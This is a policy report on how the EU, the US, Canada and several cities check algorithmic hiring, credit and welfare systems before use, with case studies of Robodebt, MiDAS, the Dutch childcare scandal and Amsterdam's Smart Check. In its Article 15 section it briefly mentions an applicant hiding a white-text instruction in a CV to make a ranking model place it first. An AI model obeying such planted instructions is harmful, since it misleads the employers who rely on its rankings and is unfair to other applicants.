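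Under Article 9, which covers risk management, the developer must first identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse it can reasonably foresee. A recruiter might misuse the CV tool, for example, by opening only the 20 highest-ranked CVs out of 500. The developer must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The Act doesn't set those thresholds, so the developer decides, within the limits of discrimination law, how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

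Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The bank will find this difficult because its past loan records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. Developers must also check for bias, which is hard without knowing facts such as applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law closely protects such information. The Act made an exception for some bias checks, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for them among the changes made in July 2026.

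Before selling a system, the developer must write technical documentation covering its design, data and test results, and keep it for ten years in case a regulator asks for it. Rejected applicants have no general right to read it. The system must also automatically log its operation. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if an applicant complains after that. Colorado's new law requires compliance records to be kept for three years.

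Article 15 requires the system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum AUC. The system must also be robust, which is demanding for a language model that may rank a different candidate higher when someone swaps the order of two CVs. The article also covers deliberate manipulation, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in white text in a CV to make the model rank it first.

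The developer then carries out the conformity assessment. It checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outside body has to examine either product. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need an independent assessor. The developer has to repeat the assessment if it later modifies the system substantially.

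Article 27 also requires the bank to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the credit model. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the model, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the regulator. Most of the software firm's customers don't have to do this for the CV tool, because private employers are generally exempt, but a city council that used the tool to hire clerks would. It's hard to see the reason for this difference, since a rejected applicant can lose as much in either case.

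Developers must also register their systems in an EU database that will be mostly public. Public authorities must register their use of a system too, but private deployers don't have to. An applicant could therefore find out that the CV tool exists without learning whether the company that rejected her uses it.

After the launch, the developer must collect information on how the system performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool could qualify. But discrimination is rarely as obvious as a crash, so the firm will have nothing to report unless it or its customers compare how the tool treats different groups. Breaking the high-risk duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

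### The sixteen-month delay

None of these high-risk duties applies to the two products yet. The first amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for listed uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports.

Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the aims as simplification, a lighter regulatory burden and a response to "acknowledged implementation challenges". The main challenge was that the European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards. Under the Act, a developer that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. Without them, it has to judge for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" data, and then certify its own compliance. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. According to Paul, Weiss, they were still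 in draft when the amendment was published on 24 July, nine days before the duties were due to start.

The case against the delay is that employers and banks keep using these systems in the meantime, and that more systems will be permanently exempt from the high-risk duties. These duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A firm with a CV tool of doubtful quality now has 16 more months to put it on sale before the duties begin.

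In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. That would have been a better compromise. A developer may need a technical standard to know whether its data are good enough, but a bank doesn't need one to write down whom its credit model could harm and how those people can complain.

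The Commission's original proposal (dated 19 November 2025 in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) would have linked the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, with a final deadline. Lawmakers instead chose a fixed date, which companies can plan for. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to start without them or postpone the duties a second time.

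### What US banks do with a new model

American banks have tested their models for much longer, to protect themselves from losses. Their main guide was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the OCC, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and a third, the FDIC, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". People with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank examine a model critically and can get it changed. They normally validate it before its first use, and the work has three main parts:

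1. They check whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. If the model is too complex for that, they can use measures of interpretability or compare it with other models. Banks often call the competing model a challenger.
2. They compare its predictions with what happened.
3. They keep monitoring it, because customers and markets change.

Suppose the bank's model gave 500 borrowers a 4% risk of default. The validators would expect 20 defaults. If the 4% figure is right and the borrowers default independently, the actual number would typically differ from 20 by about √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 4.4, by chance. With 24 defaults, the validators would have no reason to worry. With 35, the difference would be 15, which is 3.4 times the typical difference, and the bank should find out what has changed. The validators can't run this test on the applicants the bank refused.

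Validators could also use a challenger model to measure how much accuracy the bank's black box adds. If they train an additive model on the same loans and it performs as well as the black box, the bank has a good argument for using the additive model instead. Rudin's weaker proposal would require the bank to report the result.

The guidance also covers models that a bank buys. The vendor may withhold the code or data, but the bank should still learn how the model works and test how well it performs. A private employer that buys a CV tool has no equivalent guidance.

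The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so it mainly concerns harm to the bank, which limits how much it protects applicants. A lender could profit from a scorecard that turned away most young applicants, and a validator who looked only at profits and defaults might approve it.

The new text is also weaker than the old one. SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year, generally using validators with no stake in the result. The 2026 version sets no fixed interval and states that the quality of validation depends on its rigor, not on how the bank organizes it. Regulators won't criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also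 withdrew a 1997 guide specifically for examining credit-scoring models.

The guidance excludes generative AI because the regulators consider it too new and fast-changing. They plan to ask for public comments on how banks use it. For now, the guidance covers a traditional scorecard but leaves a language model that reads loan applications to the bank's general controls. This seems backwards, since the scorecard is far easier to check.

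### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and the government revised it in 2023 and 2025. It binds federal departments but not banks or private employers. Before a department uses a system to make or support decisions about people, it must fill in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the kind of decision. Each answer has a point value, and the total as a share of the maximum determines the system's impact level.

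| Level | Share of maximum | Expected effects | Expert review before use | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | Not required | Software may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | Required | Software may make it |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Required | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible | Required, and more extensive | A person |

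Departments must also give people fuller explanations at the higher levels. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. The department publishes the completed questionnaire, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can read the answers and dispute them. No other scheme described here makes as much of the assessment public by default.

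The scoring should give some credit for precautions, but its weakness is that a department's answers about its own paperwork can remove a safeguard for job applicants. Some questions award points for precautions such as consulting experts or documenting tests for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of those points has its risk score reduced by 15%. If a system that helps select job applicants scores 55%, the reduction moves it from Level III to Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision.

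The points also measure how much is at stake, not how well the system works, so a hiring tool that predicts performance perfectly could score about the same as one that picks names at random. The directive separately requires tests of the data and the system for bias and other problems, and the quality of those tests matters much more than the level.

### California's risk assessments

Since 1 January 2026, California's privacy regulations have required businesses covered by the state's privacy law to complete a risk assessment before they start using personal information in certain risky ways, including automated decisions about jobs, loans or housing. For uses that began before that date, the deadline is 31 December 2027. The business describes its purpose, the data, the benefits, the possible harms and its safeguards. The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the use if the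 risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits.

The business does this weighing itself. By April 2028 it must send the state's privacy agency a summary with an executive's signed statement that the assessments were done. It must submit a full report only if the agency or the attorney general asks. An employer might write that ranking CVs by software saves 2,000 hours of recruiters' time and poses little risk to applicants, and the claim about risk may never be checked by anyone outside the company.

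The duties to applicants apply from 1 January 2027, including for businesses that already use such a system. A business must tell people before it uses the system on them, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain how it used the system in their case if they ask.

These rules affect the CV tool more than the credit model because they exempt much of the financial data that federal privacy law already covers. Colorado's act applies to several kinds of data that California exempts, which is one reason Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects its rules to influence policy elsewhere. Even the CV tool can fall outside California's rules on automated decisions if a recruiter knows how to interpret the ranking, considers it alongside other information and has the authority to depart from it. Those conditions are stricter than New York City's, but they give employers the same incentive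 to overstate their recruiters' role.

### US federal agencies

On 3 April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, replaced the Biden administration's rules for federal agencies with memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes screening applicants for federal jobs.

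Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment, and someone who didn't work on the system must review the assessment. The agency then has to monitor the system, train its operators, keep human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any system that doesn't meet them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would seriously obstruct the agency's work, but must record the reason and report the waiver to OMB.

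The earlier version also separately required agencies to look for and reduce disparities between demographic groups. The 2025 memorandum mentions civil rights among the effects to assess but drops that requirement. An agency could therefore carefully measure a CV tool's overall accuracy without ever calculating an impact ratio.

### How Colorado gave up its impact assessments

In the United States, Colorado came closest to requiring private companies to carry out checks like the EU's. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's act on 17 May 2024, and according to Priebe and Riley (2026), it borrowed its structure from the EU AI Act. Colorado's act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by the software.

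An employer with a CV tool would have shown reasonable care by running a risk management programme, assessing the tool's impact and telling applicants about the tool, as Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains. HR Dive reported that the assessment was due every year and within 90 days of any modification. Compliance also gave a company legal protection. Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "rebuttable presumption" that a developer which complied with the specified provisions had used reasonable care, so the state would have had to prove otherwise.

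Polis signed the act with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, according to KUNC (2026). Five other leading Colorado Democrats later pressed the legislature to delay it. One of them was Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to enforce it. The start date moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser over Colorado's AI Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued, among other things, that the act compelled speech, was too vague and burdened commerce between states. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side and, according to Barnes & Thornburg, argued that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would itself make companies discriminate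 by race and sex.

The Justice Department's argument has some force against a company that adjusts people's scores by race to even out the results, but it is much weaker against an impact assessment. Measuring the approval rates of two groups doesn't treat any applicant differently, and a lender that finds a gap can often reduce it by choosing another model that ignores race.

Weiser agreed to hold off enforcement, legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, all without a court decision. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive". The privacy group EPIC stresses that the act had become a prime target of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

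| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Disclosures to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes | Yes |
| Notices to people affected | Yes | Yes |

The second column follows summaries by Davis Polk and McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. People can also still correct false data and ask for human review.

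The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. The developer of the CV tool must tell employers about its intended uses, the categories of training data and its "known limitations", and give instructions for monitoring and review. But the developer doesn't have to look for limitations, so a firm that never tests its tool has less to disclose than one that tests thoroughly and finds that the tool marks down older applicants. The 2024 act would at least have required every deployer to consider once a year whether its tool had such problems.

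Under the replacement, when an applicant wins a discrimination case under Colorado's other laws, courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault, Davis Wright Tremaine explain. Contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party are void, so a vendor of the CV tool could no longer protect itself by making every customer promise to cover its losses. Developers generally aren't liable when a deployer uses a system in a way the developer didn't intend. Before 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation before taking action, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

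The lawsuit hadn't ended when Mills reported on it in October 2026, and enforcement was still frozen. What happens next is unclear because lawyers disagree about xAI's deadline for requesting an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine thought it was 11 June, while McDermott and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) tie it to the end of the state's rulemaking. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the state must adopt its rules before 1 January 2027. If the later deadline is right, xAI could file as late as January, and enforcement would stay frozen into 2027. EPIC points out that the replacement law drops many of the disputed provisions, so some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot. That could end the case sooner.

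Weiser won't be in charge by then. Jena Griswold won the November election for attorney general, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*.

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so no company had to complete an impact assessment under it, and the act's history doesn't prove that such assessments don't work. It is better evidence of how very hard it was politically for a single state to keep a broad duty of care when its own governor had doubts, companies objected and the federal government went to court.

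### Proposals that lawmakers haven't adopted

The most ambitious proposal is to license algorithms before anyone can sell them. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt suggested a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and how much harm they could do, and would set standards for testing and disclosure. Developers of the most dangerous algorithms would have to prove them safe and effective before selling them. Tutt argued that lawsuits would not be enough to control algorithms, because the harms algorithms cause are hard to foresee, to trace and to blame on anyone.

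This argument applies well to rejected applicants, who usually can't tell that software was involved. The comparison with medicine is weaker in other respects. A pill works much the same in Ohio and Oregon, but a CV tool's errors depend on who applies, which jobs are open and how recruiters use the ranking. A licence based on one employer's data might therefore mean little at another. Developers also update their models often, so the agency would have to either examine each version or allow unchecked changes to the approved one.

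The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a milder scheme first proposed in Congress in 2019, would require large companies to assess the impact of automated systems used for critical decisions, before and after introducing them. The companies would send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish some of the information. Sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no version has become law.

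California's Assembly Bill 1018 would have made developers evaluate a system's performance, including any disparate impact, before companies used it for decisions such as those about jobs and loans. Outside auditors would have checked compliance later. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that September and never became law. It would have filled a gap in California's privacy regulations, which require a business to weigh risks but not to show anyone a test result.

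### Is checking before use worth the cost?

The cost of compliance looks manageable for a developer that already has a quality management system. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to comply with the proposed AI Act, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, adding 5% to 9% in total. A study commissioned for the same proposal estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large bank already has one, but a small firm with a single CV tool might decide not to launch the tool because of this expense.

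The benefit of this spending depends on how often checks find serious faults, which nobody has measured well. Suppose employers run 100,000 applicants a year through the CV tool, and a hidden fault wrongly screens out 1% of them. If one check in ten catches a fault like this, checks cost about €145 for each applicant spared in the first year, using the higher estimate of €14,500 per check. If the firm also has to build a €330,000 quality system for this one product, the figure rises to about €3,400. Paying €145 to give someone a fair chance at a job seems clearly worthwhile, but paying €3,400 is debatable.

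The strongest reason to check a system before launch is that people can't easily get back what they lose to a fault found later. If a fault in a hiring system comes to light after a year, other people have the jobs and the employers may have deleted the rejected applicants' CVs. A defendant jailed because of a faulty system can't recover the months he spent there. Fixing the same fault before launch takes the developer some extra work, and no one is harmed. This reason applies most clearly when a decision is hard to reverse and many organizations use the same product.

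The checks should be ones that a system can fail, but much of the paperwork can be completed whatever the system does. An employer's assessment might conclude that "the risk of bias is low because the tool doesn't use names" without any testing. The simplest protection is to make the organization state in advance which results would stop the launch, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 or a 45% default rate among borrowers predicted to have a 30% risk. The AI Act comes close by requiring thresholds to be set beforehand, though developers choose the thresholds themselves.

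Self-assessment also creates a conflict of interest, because a delay hurts the firm while applicants suffer most of the harm from a mistake. A second reviewer can find many problems that the first missed. New York's Comptroller, for example, found many more potential violations of the hiring-audit law than the city department that had reviewed the same companies. But outside assessors may not be independent, since the developer often picks and pays them. Under a 2026 law that Mills describes, California will certify some independent organizations that verify AI companies' safety claims, but the law doesn't require employers to have their CV tools checked.

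Some faults appear only in practice, which is the best objection to relying on any test before use. No laboratory test would show that a recruiter stops reading after the twentieth CV. An employer can find some of these faults without harming anyone by running the tool for a few months while recruiters decide as usual, without seeing its rankings. The employer then compares the applicants the tool would have rejected with those the recruiters hired. This doesn't show how the applicants the recruiters rejected would have done in the job, but it can show, for example, that the tool would have rejected a quarter of the people who are now doing it well.

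## What do failures in deployed systems show about the checks?

A simpler model would have helped in few of the best-documented failures of automated decision systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, already used a one-line calculation when it claimed false debts from hundreds of thousands of people. Testing the systems on real cases, and changing the rule for everyone after a successful appeal, would have prevented more harm than simplifying the models. These cases come from governments because courts, inquiries and auditors have forced them to open their records, which rarely happens to banks or employers.

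### Robodebt: an average treated as a fact

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for overpayments by dividing a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and comparing the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, the government treated the average as their real income and demanded money back.

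Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income is A$20,800, which averages A$800 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the scheme calculates that she was overpaid A$325 a fortnight and owes A$4,225, when she owes nothing.

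The calculation could be wrong even when the tax records were accurate. Before Robodebt, staff sometimes averaged incomes, but they also asked employers for the real figures. Robodebt largely dropped that step and left people to find payslips that could be several years old.

The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis and collected about A$751 million. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

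Recalculating a few hundred debts from payslips would have exposed the error before launch. Two other checks found it, but officials carried on. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts to rest on averages. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that the averages proved nothing, but each ruling could correct only the debt of the person who had appealed. A government appeal would have put the question before a higher court, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method on everyone else.

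### MiDAS: a mismatch treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated findings of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system compared benefit claims with employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. When the records didn't match, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, but many people had stopped claiming and no longer checked it. If they didn't answer within about ten days, the system could automatically issue a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

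Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records doesn't prove. MiDAS therefore measured the wrong thing, and more accurate matching wouldn't have fixed that.

The agency later reviewed its findings and judged that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated ones were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The 44% error rate is discouraging for human review, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number of people falsely accused at 40,000.

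Lawsuits and complaints from claimants' lawyers exposed the problem, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle one of the cases. From the first week, an official could have run a much cheaper check by examining ten findings at random. With 85% of findings wrong, that sample would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least five mistakes.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

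The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefits, and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Staff saw a high score but not the reasons for it, so they couldn't have explained it to the applicant.

Once the authority suspected fraud, it could stop payments and demand that parents repay years of benefits, sometimes over a missing signature. Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center, and most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text, and it took a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament to establish what had happened. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

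This is the strongest case for model transparency. Anyone who read a list of the inputs would have seen citizenship. A tester could also have measured its effect by scoring the same application twice, changing only the citizenship.

Removing citizenship from the model would have changed which families came under suspicion, but not how the authority treated them. The authority demanded full repayment because it read the law strictly, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Some accusations did not begin with the model. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* ("Algorithm policy cannot prevent a new benefits scandal", 2023) addresses how families are selected, proposing a binding human rights assessment and a ban on using people's origin in risk profiles.

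### Smart Check: Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software for screening welfare applications, in 2019, the year the childcare scandal became widely known. Caseworkers can pass suspicious applications to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

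Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. It couldn't legally share applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as probably the first of its kind.

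The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves an analyst can plot and check. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postal code. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

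The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its objections persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. In a group of 1,600 applicants, that would be 48 people. A model that caught all 48 and wrongly flagged just 5% of the others would still send about 78 people who had committed no fraud to investigators. (Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so the real balance would have been somewhat better.)

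The first model treated applicants without Dutch nationality worse on most measures, but not all. These figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
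| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By the measure in the last row, the model was harsher on Dutch applicants. The figures imply that past decisions labelled about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. As with COMPAS, no imperfect model could have equalized every row while those rates differed. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, so the difference in rates may have reflected caseworkers' judgment as well as differences between the applicants.

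To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records hold 100 people with non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with Western nationality, 40 of them labelled. In a standard version of the method, each labelled non-Western case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, and each labelled Western case gets 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25. For the remaining cases, the weights are swapped, with 1.25 for non-Western and 0.83 for Western. The weighted share labelled worth investigating is then half in both groups, so inputs that stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

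This worked on the older applications. The two groups' shares of wrongly flagged people became almost equal, but the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background could leave migrant women or people in certain postal codes worse off without anyone noticing.

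### What the pilot found

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, although the aim was to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

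The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If that is the only difference between the two groups, a score converts like this:

real odds = score odds × (odds in the live group / odds in the training data)

The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases but 7% of live applicants need investigating, the odds for a live applicant with that score are 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.096. Someone just above the threshold would then have roughly a 9% chance of needing an investigation, not 56%. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have raised the threshold, but has no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

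The city's final evaluation was more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to reconcile with the investigation, whose figures also came from the city. Neither side had a proper comparison, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, as Lighthouse Reports explains. Splitting applications at random between the model and caseworkers would have provided one.

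The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, since 1,600 applications may have been too few to detect the gap reliably. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The *z* value would be 1.4, so the gap could well be due to chance. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the relative gap would be the same but *z* would be 2.1, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96.

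In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the checks work?

On one reading, the checks worked. The city set out what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of people and abandoned it when it failed. Robodebt's officials had clearer evidence of failure and continued for years. Paul de Koning, who managed the city's pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, and some of the faults look fixable.

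De Zwart and the Participation Council think the city should never have automated this task. They don't consider people's past behaviour a legitimate basis for suspecting a new applicant, even if the errors are evenly distributed. De Zwart suggested building software to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Better safeguards might not persuade the people affected. In a study of benefit recipients described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in such systems only slightly.

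The first reading is right about the pilot but overstates how well the earlier checks worked. The expert reviews all approved the model, and it appeared fair in the bias test on older applications. The problem showed up only when the model was used on live applications, and by then people were facing investigations because of it. The Participation Council was able to question proportionality without any model, and did so 20 months before the city stopped.

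Stopping the pilot didn't remove the bias. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, as the model had in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to relying on caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center. Since the city rejected the software for discriminating, it should hold its staff to the same test.

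### Can a public register give early warning?

A register of algorithms lists the systems a government uses, so that journalists, lawyers and residents can ask about them before a scandal. But the listing can come late. The city submitted Smart Check to the register in spring 2023, after more than three years of work and after Lighthouse Reports had already asked for the documents under public records law.

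The entry is also misleading. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but gives no results from the pilot. It still claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally. A city reading the entry while planning a similar tool might reasonably conclude that Amsterdam's had worked.

Other Dutch register entries are incomplete or missing. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* list classes a tool for detecting illegal holiday rentals as "impactful" but leaves the field for an impact assessment blank. Gemeente.nu reported that Rotterdam had 20 algorithms in its register when the city's auditors identified more than 60, and that most municipalities hadn't published any. In 2023, Amsterdam's auditors recommended that the city complete its register and inform people personally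 when it used their data. The city accepted both recommendations in its *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023).

Even so, the Dutch register gives outsiders a starting point. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025) examines how the ten largest municipalities comply with data protection law, using the register and other public documents. Auditors learn more when they can inspect the systems directly. In 2022 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, tested nine government algorithms and found that six didn't meet its standards.

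The United Kingdom made its transparency records compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. That December, the Guardian reported that the welfare department had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability and nationality in a model that vets claims for benefit advances. Campaigners uncovered this through a freedom of information request. The newspaper counted nine entries in the government's register, against an independent count of at least 55 automated tools in public use. A parliamentary committee put the number of records at 33 in January 2025, still well below the number of tools.

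New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies report. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported these tools and the other 39 reported none. The list doesn't show whether the increase came from more tools or more honest reporting.

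Some entries are informative. The city's child welfare agency describes a model that ranks open investigations by the risk of severe harm, so that a quality team can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 a year. The agency explains that investigators don't see the scores and that it trained the model on 815,284 past records. But it gives no error rates, and it describes the inputs only as its own data on families' involvement with child welfare. The news site The Markup had reported in May 2025 that a family's neighbourhood, age and mental health could affect the score. The agency updated the model that year, but a parent couldn't tell from the entry whether the inputs had changed.

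When agencies report on their own AI tools, nobody checks what they leave out. In August 2026, the State Comptroller, whose office separately audited the city's enforcement of its hiring law, published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that he found the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, and that some risk assessments were voluntary. According to the news site Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partly carried out each of his three earlier recommendations and still lacked procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026 to evaluate tools and take complaints. It had six budgeted positions by the summer, but the city had announced nothing further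 about its work.

New York State has the same problem. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies had publicly reported AI that could directly affect people.

A complete register could still miss a scheme like Robodebt. New York City's definition covers tools that use machine learning, predictive analytics or similar analysis, and an official could easily decide that dividing by 26 does not qualify. A better register would cover any automated rule that can deprive someone of money or liberty, and would require each entry to include the rule's error rates and pilot results.

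### Which failures would transparency have prevented?

The four systems failed in different ways, and only one had a fault that a readable model would clearly have exposed:

| System | What went wrong | Would a readable model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Wrong rule (an average used as real income), and appeals that didn't change it | No, the rule was already simple |
| MiDAS | Wrong target (a mismatch counted as fraud), and accusations people never saw | No |
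| Dutch childcare model | Wrong data (citizenship as an input), and no reasons to appeal against | Partly: it would have exposed the input, but not stopped the demands for full repayment |
| Smart Check | Wrong data (unrepresentative cases with subjective labels) | No, the model was already readable |

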